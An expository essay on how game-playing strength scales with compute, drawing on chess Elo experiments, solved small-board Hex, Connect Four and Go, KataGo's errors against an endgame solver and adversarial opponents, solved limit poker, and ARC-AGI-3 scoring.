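Suppose a program gains g Elo points with every doubling. If its rating is R_0 with compute C_0, its rating with compute C is

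R = R_0 + g × log2(C / C_0).

A gain of D points therefore takes 2^(D/g) times as much compute. If g is 70, a program needs twice the compute to gain 70 points, 32 times to gain 350, and 1,024 times to gain 700. The last 70 of those 700 points take about as much additional compute as all the others together. If the price of compute halves every two years, a fixed budget buys another 35 points each year. If prices stop falling, spending has to double for each further 70 points.

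Tree search helps explain this pattern, because its work grows exponentially with depth. If each extra ply (a move by one side) multiplies the work by 5.5, doubling the compute adds about 0.4 plies. If each ply adds a similar number of points, each doubling also adds a similar number of points.

A post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, uses chess ratings as an example of diminishing returns to computing power. But whether the returns diminish depends on how strength is measured, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give each player a strength s, so that player A's expected score against player B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). The Elo rating is then 400 × log10(s), plus a constant. If each doubling of compute adds g Elo points, s grows as compute to the power g/120. At 120 points per doubling, a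 program with twice the compute has twice the strength, and its expected score against the same program with half the compute is two-thirds of the points.

### Doubling the search in chess

In 1982 Ken Thompson, co-builder of the chess machine Belle, had it play itself with one side searching a ply deeper. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports that the extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points over depths of three to eight plies, or about 100 points per doubling of compute. The gain showed no sign of shrinking as depth increased. Four later self-play experiments found average gains of roughly 200 to 230 points per ply.

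Heinz pointed out that none of these experiments had enough games to detect a decline. Thompson played only 20 games per match, and Heinz estimated that at least 1,000 were needed. He played 17,150 games with the program Fritz 6, at depths of five to twelve plies, and found diminishing returns with 95% confidence. As both sides searched deeper, the side with the extra ply won less often and drew more often. In a later version with 3,000 games per match, the value of one more ply fell from 169 points at six plies to 84 at twelve.

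Newer programs also gain less from each successive doubling of time or positions searched. Houdini 3 gained 303 points when its search grew from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move, but only 79 when it grew from two million to four million. According to the Stockfish team's *Useful data*, an older version of Stockfish gained about 130 points per doubling over three doublings from a base of ten seconds per game, and 73 from a base of one minute. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points from four successive doublings.

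The gain from each doubling also depends on the program. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than the 2016 version of Stockfish did. A projection from one program's results may therefore be wrong for its successor.

### Training where perfect play is known

These chess experiments compare programs only with one another. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, where the program MoHex can play perfectly. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, varying their size and training time, and saved 2,800 versions during training. He set perfect play at zero on the Elo scale, so each version's rating showed how far it was from perfect play.

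The best achievable rating rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, or about 150 with each doubling, until it levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones well. This is the best support in the record for the second premise, because Jones could predict both how fast play improved and where the improvement stopped.

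The factor of seven by which strong play became harder is also small compared with the growth in the number of possible arrangements. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's stone, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. Nobody knows whether the factor for strong play stays at seven on much larger boards, where there is no perfect player to compare with.

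Jones also varied the amount of search during play. On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search. This tradeoff held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

Neumann and Gros ran a similar study on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five stones and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They trained 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, and compared them with a perfect solver for Connect Four and a nearly perfect one for Pentago. In both games, the best ratings rose by about 66 points for each doubling of training compute, or 220 for each tenfold increase, until play was nearly optimal. This is less than half the rate in Hex. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or the design of the networks.

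The largest Connect Four networks came within ten Elo points of the solver, so AlphaZero's method can produce stronger play than that of Kong and colleagues' program, which made errors in every game.

An agent rated "level with perfect play" can still make mistakes. In Hex the first player can always win, so an agent that alternates colours against a perfect opponent can score at most half the points. When Jones measured training times, he counted an agent as almost perfect at 50 Elo points below perfect play. By the Elo formula, such an agent would score 0.43 against a perfect opponent, which means losing about one in seven of the games it should win. An agent ten points below would lose about one in 35. These ratings come from complete games, so they are of little use for judging how an agent plays unfamiliar positions. Neumann and Gros found that a network's errors on positions labelled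 by a solver were a poor guide to its playing strength.

### The historical record, inside and outside games

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in the history of chess and Go programs. They found gains of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go for each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Source | What increased | Elo points per doubling |
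|---|---|---|
| Ken Thompson's Belle, in Heinz | search, chess | about 100 |
| Stockfish, from one minute per game | thinking time, chess | about 73 |
| rebel13.nl, Komodo Dragon 2.5 | thinking time, chess | 55 falling to 34 |
| Jones | training, Hex | about 150 |
| Neumann and Gros | training, Connect Four and Pentago | about 66 |
| Thompson, Ge and Manso | computing power over time, chess and Go | about 73 |

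The study also covered weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In these fields too, performance improved roughly linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Thompson, Ge and Manso estimate that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement across the five fields.

That range probably overstates the importance of compute alone. Programs and machines improved over the same decades, and a historical correlation cannot fully separate their effects. Chess allows a better test because we can still run old programs.

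### Old programs on new machines

hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, matched Stockfish 3, released in 2013, against Stockfish 13, released in 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast between those years. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as its successor. An eightfold increase gave it 189 Elo points, which is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list and 30% of the larger gap in the Stockfish team's own tests.

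In a second experiment, hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, on a modern processor with about 200 times its original compute. Rebel lost 1,893 of 1,911 games to Stockfish 13 and drew the rest. hippke estimated from this result that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to 2689. This gain of 274 points is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a new one.

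Hardware's 23% share of progress in chess depends on which change we make first, because a better program gets more out of additional compute. Stockfish 13 needed only 20,000 positions per move to match Rebel searching 16 million, and Rebel had searched about 90,000 on its original machine. So if the better program had come first, software would have added more than 274 points before the hardware improved, and the faster machine would then have added several hundred more.

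Software has kept improving. The Stockfish team reports that version 14, from July 2021, needs about six times as much time as version 17, from September 2024, to match it in ten-second games. In one-minute games it needs 16 times as much, so the software gains over just over three years were equivalent to four doublings of thinking time.

A change to the program can also improve play without extra compute. Cohen-Solal (2025), in *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games*, compared search methods on 22 games with equal time per move. His best method runs the same search as an existing one but plays the move the search selected most often, instead of the one with the highest estimated value. It came first in all 22 games with one second per move, and in 17 with ten seconds.

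This weakens the argument from games in one respect, because cheaper compute alone would have produced much less progress in chess than we have seen. The rest depended on new methods, and there is no formula for predicting when people will find them.

### What draws do to the scale

In chess, the gain from each doubling of compute shrinks as programs get stronger, but part of the decline comes from the way Elo counts draws. In *Time handicap tournament. LC0 and SF11*, mmt (2020) played two copies of Leela against each other and gave one twice as much time. The copy with more time won 158 games, lost 16 and drew 826. It won about ten times as often as it lost, but its rating advantage was only 49 points. With the same ratio of wins to losses and 45% draws, the advantage would have been 168 points.

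H. G. Muller raised this possibility in the TalkChess thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, and Adam Hair replied that the decline per doubling is much smaller if one leaves out the draws.

The Stockfish team deals with the problem by playing each opening twice, with the colours reversed, and comparing how many of these pairs each program wins. Its measure, which it calls normalised game pair Elo, is

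100 × log10(W / L),

where W is the number of pairs the program won 1½–½ plus twice the number it won 2–0, and L is the same for its opponent. Pairs that end 1–1 do not count.

The data for Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17 show how much the choice of measure matters. Version 14 was given more time, while version 17's time stayed the same. The table gives version 14's average gain per doubling in games that started from balanced openings.

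| Starting time for each side | Increase in version 14's time | Ordinary Elo | Game pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 to 4 times | 49 | 66 |
| 10 seconds | 4 to 8 times | 26 | 61 |
| 60 seconds | 1 to 4 times | 26 | 52 |
| 60 seconds | 4 to 8 times | 12 | 53 |

The gain falls by three quarters from the first row to the last when measured in ordinary Elo, but by only a fifth when measured by game pairs. Draws explain only part of the decline. In Heinz's experiment, the side with the extra ply won fewer games at greater depths but lost about the same number, so its ratio of wins to losses also fell.

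The game pair measure shows more clearly which program is better, but it does not show how close either is to perfect play. The ratio is two to one whether the programs lose 1% and 2% of their games or one and two games in a million.

### The rating of a perfect player

Estimates of an Elo ceiling, which would show how much engines can still improve, are weak. In the TalkChess thread *Doubling of time control* (2016), Kai Laskos guessed that at 3700 to 3800 points on the CCRL rating list, doubling the time would gain nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself. Chess Programming Wiki describes the underlying experiment, in which Andreas Strangmüller had Komodo 9.3 play 3,000 games at each doubling of time. Another forum member fitted the accumulated gains with a Gompertz curve, which always levels off, so the fit would have produced a ceiling whether or not the data contained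 one.

Laskos called his figure a guess and later said that such a program would almost never lose. By 2021, Stockfish 14 had reached 3745 on CCRL's list for fast games. Stockfish 17 beats it by 72 points in one-minute games from balanced openings, and Stockfish 14 still plays better with more time. The guess therefore looks too low, although CCRL's lists for different time controls are not directly comparable.

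A perfect chess player may have no single rating, because its rating would depend on its opponents. If chess is a draw, a perfect player that chose at random among the drawing moves might score lower against weak opponents than Stockfish does. Without a perfect player to test, nobody can measure even its lead over one particular program.

### Near the optimum, or unable to see the errors

The Stockfish team says that top programs now draw almost 100% of their games against similar opponents from balanced openings, especially with more time or faster hardware. In March 2026, Uri Blass claimed in the TalkChess thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* that doubling the speed once added about 70 Elo points but now adds almost none for top chess programs. De Man disputed this.

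One explanation is that these programs now make very few errors that change the result. Tests with endgame tablebases support this. In ten-second games, access to tablebases for all endings with up to six pieces added about 16 Elo points to Stockfish 11, but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. Perfect information about those endings hardly helps Stockfish 15, either because it already plays them well or because the result is usually decided before they arise.

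New versions also tend to gain less in longer games. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish at three time controls. Between version 14 and version 18, released in January 2026, its rating rose by 144 points at the shortest, 71 at the middle and 102 at the longest.

The other explanation is that similar programs miss the same things, so they don't exploit each other's mistakes. Two awari programs played a close match at the 2000 Computer Olympiad, yet each chose a wrong move at least one time in eight. In correspondence chess, players are allowed to use programs and often take days over a move, yet the earlier rounds of the world championship still produce decisive games. Human error may explain some of these, but wins between players with access to similar programs suggest that the programs can miss something.

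The Stockfish team's game pairs provide stronger evidence. Two perfect players would finish every pair 1–1, so any other score means at least one player made an error that changed a game's outcome. The table applies this test to four matches from the same data, chosen so that version 17's lead is similar in each pair of rows.

| Openings | Time for version 17 | Time for version 14 | Version 17's lead in Elo | Pairs that did not end 1–1 |
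|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 11 | 23% |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 360 seconds | 12 | 10% |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 42 | 54% |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 480 seconds | 46 | 51% |

Giving both programs several times as much compute cut the share of game pairs with a proven error by more than half when the openings were balanced. It made almost no difference with unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage. These shares are minimums, since errors can cancel out within a pair.

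The likely reason is that a player can drift from a balanced position into a slightly worse one and still draw. When one side is close to winning, a small inaccuracy more often changes the result. High draw rates therefore partly reflect how forgiving chess is from the starting position. A program's optimality gap, measured in points lost per game from that position, may be small while errors remain common in positions near the boundary between a win and a draw.

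These games were fast, with only about a second per move for version 17 in the longer matches, so they do not show how often the programs make mistakes when given hours to search. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the matches from unbalanced openings with more and more time. If play is approaching the optimum, the share of pairs that do not end 1–1 should fall towards zero. If that share stays near half while each program's moves keep changing with deeper search, many errors remain.

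That test could still miss errors that both programs share. Opponents built on different principles, or trained to find a program's weaknesses, would be more likely to expose them, as happened in Go. Researchers could also use Bourzutschky's eight-piece tables to check a program without an opponent. They could take positions from drawn games between top programs, have a current program choose moves at each doubling of compute, and count how many of its choices change the true result.

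## Go: superhuman play with the optimum unknown

The Go board fills up during a game, as in Othello, so there are no endgame tablebases to check programs against. Researchers have instead compared Go programs with perfect play by solving small boards and by using full-board endings that have an exact mathematical solution.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, and Black starts. A group of connected stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, players score a point for each of their own stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White usually receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. The value of an empty board is Black's winning margin before komi under perfect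 play, which is also the fair komi.

### The size of Go and the boards solved so far

A position is legal if every group touches an empty point. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, found that about 2.08 × 10^170 positions on the full board are legal, or about 1.2% of the 3^361 possible arrangements. His program filled the board point by point and counted together all partial boards that had the same colours, connections and groups still in need of an empty point along the edge of the filled part. The work therefore grows exponentially with the side of the board instead of the number of points. No similar shortcut is known for finding the value of a position, because a fight in one corner can depend on stones in another.

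Computers have solved Go only on boards of up to 30 points. *Solving Go on small boards* (van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, 2003) presented MIGOS, a program that solved every square board up to 5 × 5, where Black wins all 25 points. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (van der Werf and Winands) reports that by 2009 an improved version had solved most rectangular boards of up to 30 points under a basic ko rule, which bans only the immediate recapture of a single stone. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) solves these boards again under the stricter superko rule, which bans any move that recreates an earlier position. It also solves eleven boards that had not been solved under any rules.

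Experts had analysed several of the boards by hand, and the proofs show how far off they were. The table gives Black's winning margin.

| Board | Published expert analysis | Computer proof, basic ko | Computer proof, superko |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 × 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 × 7 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 × 6 | 0 or 2 | 4 | 4 |

On the 3 × 7 board, MIGOS also found a five-point win when it searched 23 plies ahead. That result held at greater depths until, at 39 plies, the program found that Black could capture everything. A result can therefore stay the same through much deeper search and still be wrong.

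The two values for 4 × 7 differ because of a single capture near the end of one line. Black could recapture only by recreating an earlier position, which superko forbids, so both players pass and White's stones survive. Under the rules MIGOS used, a pass lifts the ban, so Black recaptures and then wins the whole board.

Superko also makes Go harder to solve, because a program can't simply reuse stored results, the same problem that draws by repetition caused in checkers. Kharma and Schintke proved that reuse is safe in many cases, mainly because only positions that the winner has to create can invalidate a proof. If superko forbids one of the loser's moves, the winner still wins. Reusing results cut the work on the 3 × 7 board by a factor of almost 6,000. Their program solves 5 × 5 in about a minute and a half using 192 threads.

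Nobody has proved the value of 6 × 6 Go. Van der Werf and Winands thought in 2009 that programs like theirs should be able to prove it within five years. Kharma and Schintke found that the size of a proof grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Their two proofs for 5 × 6 took about 19 hours in total, so at this rate 6 × 6 would take their machine between 80 days and two years. They estimate 50 days or more, yet they call the board beyond reach without a qualitative advance. That seems a little pessimistic if the growth rate holds, since several machines can share the work. At the same rate, 7 × 7 would take more than 4,000 years on one machine.

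The accepted value for 7 × 7 Go comes from expert analysis and has changed once. Players had claimed solutions since 1989. Huang (2015), in *7x7 Go is weakly solved*, told a computer Go mailing list about a new solution by the Chinese professional Li Zhe. Li concluded that Black wins by nine points under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory instead of stones on the board. Van der Werf replied that human solutions like this had never been strict proofs. Another member understood Li's article to mean that the result was about 100% likely to be correct.

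In 2020, players working with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, found a cut for White on the 7x7 board that decades of analysis had missed. According to KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021), the cut probably reduces Black's margin to eight points under Japanese rules, though it stays at nine under Chinese scoring. Neither figure has been proved. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) describes a solver that has proved 16 selected three-move openings in 7x7 Killall-Go, a different game in which White only has to keep one group alive.

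The KataGo project has published large opening books for small boards. They put the fair komi under Chinese-style scoring at 4 for 6 × 6, 9 for 7 × 7, 10 for 8 × 8 and 7 for 9 × 9. The main 7 × 7 lines hardly changed while the book grew fiftyfold. This stability is encouraging, but the 3 × 7 result shows why it is not proof. On 8 × 8, the program changed its evaluation of several important openings. On 9 × 9, its evaluations of some moves are uncertain as early as the second move. A February 2026 update made the 9 × 9 books about 70% larger, and some lines that had looked like draws became wins or losses. Most of the drawn openings stayed the same, according to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026).

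### Endings that split into independent regions

Late in a game, stones that nobody can capture may divide the board into regions where a few points are still at stake. If a move in one region can't affect another, a program can analyse each region separately. With ten regions of 50 positions each, it has to evaluate 500 local positions instead of 50^10 whole-board combinations, or almost 10^17.

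A player may answer a move in one region by playing in another, so one player may move twice in a row in the same region. The program therefore can't treat each region as a small game with alternating turns. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, allows for this by giving each region a value. The value records the positions either player could reach by moving there first, the positions either could reach from those, and so on until the region is settled. The theory also has rules for adding and comparing these values.

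The incentive of a move is how much it improves the position for the player who makes it. Suppose three regions remain and each takes one move to settle.

| Region | If Black moves there first | If White moves there first | Incentive for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black gains 3 | White gains 3 | 3 |
| B | Black gains 2 | White gains 2 | 2 |
| C | Black gains 1 | White gains 1 | 1 |

If Black starts with A, White takes B and Black takes C, so Black gains 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 points. If Black starts with B, White takes A and Black gains 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. Starting with C also gives 0. Black should therefore take the region with the highest incentive, and can know this without searching through the possible orders of play.

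Real regions often have follow-up moves, which can make incentives hard to rank. A move that gains one point and threatens ten more is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than one that gains two. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) uses a solver for its tests that plays the move with the best incentive when there is one. Otherwise, the solver runs a minimax search among only the moves whose incentives no other move beats. It can solve full-board endings that last more than 60 moves, as long as walls of safe stones separate the regions.

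### KataGo against the solver

KataGo uses AlphaZero's method with several improvements to training. Husna and Müller tested a strong version of its network and a much smaller, weaker one on four sets of positions:

- 22 original puzzles from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go endings, in which White is to play and can win by half a point.
- Modified versions of the same 22 puzzles, with clearer walls so that the solver can analyse them.
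- 126 "perfect game" positions, which arose when the solver played out nine of the modified puzzles against itself.
- 371 simpler positions made from parts of one puzzle, known as C.11.

A move counted as correct if it was one of the solver's optimal moves. The table shows each network's average success rate over five runs, both without search and with a search of 100 visits (KataGo's term for simulations).

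| Positions | Weak network alone | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network alone | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of C.11 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are much easier. Many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, whereas the puzzles have only one or two, and positions get simpler as a game approaches its end. Success on the puzzles is probably a poor guide to how often KataGo makes mistakes in ordinary games, because the puzzles are decided by half a point and have long sequences of nearly equal moves.

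The two networks differ by almost 6,400 points on KataGo's self-play Elo scale. Taken literally, that means the weaker network would score about one point in 10^16 games against the stronger one. Yet with a 100-visit search, the stronger network missed about a quarter of the original puzzles.

Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the original and modified puzzles at the highest setting. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In a set of 22, each puzzle is worth 4.5 percentage points, so a few changed answers could cause a noticeable drop. It is safer to conclude that more search stopped helping reliably than that it made KataGo worse in general. Even so, the result is evidence against the premise that each doubling of compute removes a predictable part of the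 optimality gap. In the chess endings, by contrast, Leela's errors kept falling with almost every increase in search.

KataGo also played the solver from the perfect-game positions. It took White, the side with a forced win, so it could lose only by making a mistake. It kept the win in 90.8% of the games. Haque and colleagues report in their talk that KataGo won 109 games and lost 11, and that the solver won all 120 games when it played White. KataGo used 500 visits per move according to the paper but 100 according to the talk, so it is unclear how much search produced this result. At the 98.3% success rate for single moves, KataGo would lose about one game in ten if each game required six decisions. KataGo won every match from the C.11 positions.

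### How a search settles on a losing move

In puzzle C.3, White has one winning move, K1. The strong network gave it a probability of 10%, and gave three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. A search of 200,000 visits never found K1. KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at 30% to 34%, when it should have been 100%, and its estimates for the winning and losing moves were similar. After about 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to F11, a losing move that the network had initially given a low probability.

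In the modified C.11 puzzle, the estimates were wrong in the other direction, giving losing moves good chances of winning. KataGo switched to a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but its estimate for that move later fell and it switched to a losing one.

As with Leela in the chess endings, the search goes wrong because the network's estimates are wrong. When the network rates good and bad moves nearly the same, small errors determine which move the search explores most. It then searches that move more deeply, but the positions it reaches are still many moves from the end of the game, so the new estimates may contain the same mistake. The search explores the winning move too little to find that it wins.

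These endings make the problem worse because they can be played in so many orders. Ten regions that each take one move can be settled in 3.6 million orders. The solver avoids this by comparing the regions directly, whereas KataGo has to find their relative values by searching the whole board. Husna and Müller found that KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, and that it often chose a simple capture over a slightly more valuable move elsewhere.

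The KataGo project's method for building opening books is a partial remedy. After the search picks a move, the program excludes that move and searches again, so that the next-best moves get thousands of visits too. The project reports that this corrects many errors KataGo makes in normal play. The method takes much more computation and still relies on the network's evaluation of the position at the end of each line.

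### Any win instead of the best local move

The solver can also show whether KataGo finds the move with the best incentive or just one that wins. The two differ when a player has points to spare. If Black is already half a point ahead in the example with regions A, B and C, starting with A wins by 2.5 points and starting with B wins by 0.5, but only A has the best incentive.

Husna and Müller compared the two standards in positions where one incentive was clearly best. The table gives the strong network's results.

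| Positions | Search | Chose an optimal move | Chose a move with the best incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect games (125) | none | 92.6% | 82.4% |
| Perfect games (125) | 100 visits | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Parts of C.11 (345) | none | 100% | 72.8% |
| Parts of C.11 (345) | 100 visits | 100% | 73.8% |

In the C.11 positions, KataGo always kept the best result but missed the best incentive more than a quarter of the time, and searching made almost no difference. This is probably because its training mainly rewards winning. When several moves seem to win, training does little to teach it which is worth slightly more. KataGo also learns to predict the score, but this evidently didn't teach it to rank the local moves accurately. Husna and Müller say their experiments weren't detailed enough to explain the problem fully.

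This habit does no harm while every plausible move wins. But when half a point decides the game, as in the original puzzles, a player needs to know the relative values of local moves.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The solver plays perfectly, but it doesn't look for KataGo's weaknesses. Tony Wang and colleagues trained programs to do that. Husna and Müller report that these programs won over 99% of their games when KataGo used no search, and over 97% when it used some.

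Haque and colleagues describe two of the attacks. The first exploited a programming oversight that made KataGo pass when it was far ahead, even though ending the game there made it lose. This was easy to fix. The second, the "cyclic attack", exploits a weakness in how the network evaluates positions. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring before KataGo detects the danger.

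In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences against the cyclic attack, including training on examples of it and using a different kind of network. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program, mostly with new versions of it.

These results don't contradict KataGo's superhuman rating, because the rating measures typical strength, which is a program's average score against the opponents it usually meets. Worst-case strength is its score against whichever opponent does best against it. If p(σ) is how often the program meets opponent σ, and u(σ) is its average score against that opponent, then

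typical strength = Σ_σ p(σ) × u(σ), and worst-case strength = min_σ u(σ).

A perfect player that alternates colours averages at least 0.5 points per game against any opponent. KataGo, using some search, averaged less than 0.03 against opponents trained to beat it. If those games alternated colours, KataGo's worst-case score was at least 0.47 below a perfect player's, where the largest possible gap is 0.5. By this measure, KataGo is almost as far from perfect play as a program can be, though it beats every human in normal games.

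Training a successful opponent gives a lower bound on the worst-case gap. If attempts to train one fail, the gap may still be large, because a different training method might have succeeded. Showing that the gap is small would require a proof covering every reply, and no such proof exists for full-size Go. More training and search have greatly improved typical strength, but there is much less evidence that they improve worst-case strength at a similar rate.

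### How many stones could a perfect player give?

Go players even out a difference in strength by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. The number of extra stones is also a natural measure of the optimality gap. Players have long guessed, on very little evidence, that a perfect player could give a top professional a handicap of two to four stones.

A rough calculation of what they imply starts from komi, which is usually about seven points on the full board. If that is fair, the player to move is seven points ahead, and changing whose turn it is shifts the margin by about 14. A handicap of two stones without komi is then worth about 21 points, and each further stone adds 14. The table assumes that the weaker player makes 120 moves and the perfect player loses no points.

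| Handicap | Approximate value | Average loss per move that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 stones | 21 points | 0.18 points |
| 3 stones | 35 points | 0.29 points |
| 4 stones | 49 points | 0.41 points |

The difference between two stones and four is less than a quarter of a point per move. Nobody can measure a professional's or a program's average loss that accurately on the full board, because that would require knowing the true value of positions in the opening and middle game. Husna and Müller counted wrong moves in endings, so their results don't give this average either. Experts overlooked losses of about this size in awari.

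Experts have also judged perfect play poorly on small Go boards. Published analysis was off by 16 points on the value of 3 × 7 and by at least eight on that of 4 × 7, depending on the ko rule. Kharma and Schintke have released their solver, so researchers could use it to measure how many points KataGo loses per move on boards of up to 30 intersections. Extending the results to the full board, which has 361 intersections, would still be a large step.

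The handicap a perfect player could give may not be a single number, because it would depend on the opponent, as a perfect chess player's rating would. A player that knew the cyclic attack might be able to give KataGo a large handicap while being far from perfect.

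## What changes when the rules are unknown or not fixed

Nobody knows how to play perfect Go, but its rules determine what perfect play is, and a large enough computer could find it without any further information. This is because board games meet five conditions:

- The player knows the rules, and they stay the same.
- The number of states is finite, and a program can list them.
- Both players can see everything that affects the result.
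- Every game ends in a result that the rules define.
- A program can practise as often as it likes on an exact copy of the game.

The third premise of the argument from games is that open environments resemble games in the respects that matter. We can test this premise on cases that lack one or more of these conditions. If extra compute still brings behaviour close to the best possible in such a case, the missing condition was not essential.

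### Hidden cards

Poker players can't see each other's cards, and this changes what a solution is. Take a tiny version with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against the jack and loses two against the king. If the opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack a fraction b of the time, calling is worth on average

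(2b − 2) / (1 + b)

chips. That is better than folding only if b is more than one third. So the position has no value of its own, because its value depends on what the opponent does with cards the player can't see. For this reason Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, say that Allis's idea of a strong solution is not well defined for such games.

The game as a whole still has a value. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better on average by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, every equilibrium gives the same average result, which is the game's value. Perfect play means following an equilibrium strategy, which usually requires choosing moves at random with the right probabilities.

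A strategy's exploitability is the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's average result against whichever opponent does best against it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each loses 0.1 points per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The game's value is zero, so the exploitability is 0.1.

The opponents trained against KataGo gave only a lower bound on this worst-case gap. In some poker games, a program can calculate the best possible opponent and therefore the exact gap.

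Bowling and colleagues did this for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. The game has 3.16 × 10^17 states, fewer than checkers, and 3.19 × 10^14 decision points. Their program played against itself and kept a running total, for each action at each decision point, of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It reset any negative total to zero and then chose actions in proportion to the totals. If the totals were 0 for folding, 3 for calling and 1 for raising, it would next call 75% of the time and raise 25%.

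After 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 4,800 processor cores 68.5 days, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the unit of stakes. Bowling and colleagues had set one thousandth as the level at which they would call the game "essentially" solved. They imagined someone playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, always making the best choice against the strategy. Results in a single game have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck could hide an average advantage of up to

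1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105

big blinds. With a smaller advantage than this, even the ideal opponent would have at least a one in twenty chance of finishing behind after a lifetime of play.

The threshold is based on what a person could detect, so a loss below it isn't necessarily negligible. Over those 61 million games, the strategy would lose about 60,000 big blinds more than an exact equilibrium strategy would. More passes would have reduced its exploitability further, so more computation could still narrow the gap despite the hidden information. But the hidden information meant that solving the game required a lot of computation for its size. The project used about 900 core-years, a similar order of magnitude to Takizawa's search for Othello, which has about 30 billion times as many positions.

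In 1997 Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer wrote that people would probably never solve full-scale poker. The method that has since essentially solved the two-player limit version needs the exact probability of every deal, and its guarantee depends on having two players with opposed interests. With three or more players, different equilibria can give a player different results, and following one offers no protection if the others follow another. *A Simple Form of Poker "Essentially" Solved*, a post on the blog Preposterous Universe, points out that people rarely play the limit game, and that the no-limit and multiplayer games they do play are much harder to solve.

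### Rules the player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how players do when, unlike poker players, they don't know the rules. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or what the goal is.

The games in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) have fixed rules, which the developers know. The paper describes a program that maps the states a player can reach in a level. For the first level of one game, the program calculated that random moves win exactly one time in 355. Developers can therefore have a complete map of a small level even though the player doesn't know how it works.

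More computation can't fully make up for not knowing the rules. Suppose a level has nine identical buttons and pressing the right one ends it. A player who knows the right button needs one press, while a newcomer with no clues needs five on average, however long they think first. Experience of similar games might suggest which buttons to try first. The best possible result for a newcomer therefore depends on which games they have reason to expect, whereas in chess it follows from the rules alone.

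The foundation's scoring takes this into account by comparing AI systems with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI system needs a, its score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Taking ten times as many would score 1%, but testers stop the system at five times the person's number. Later levels count for more in the score for a whole game. That score can't exceed 100%, so finishing one level in fewer actions than the person can only make up for slower play on another. Only actions in the game count, and there is no limit on thinking time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, not how much compute it uses.

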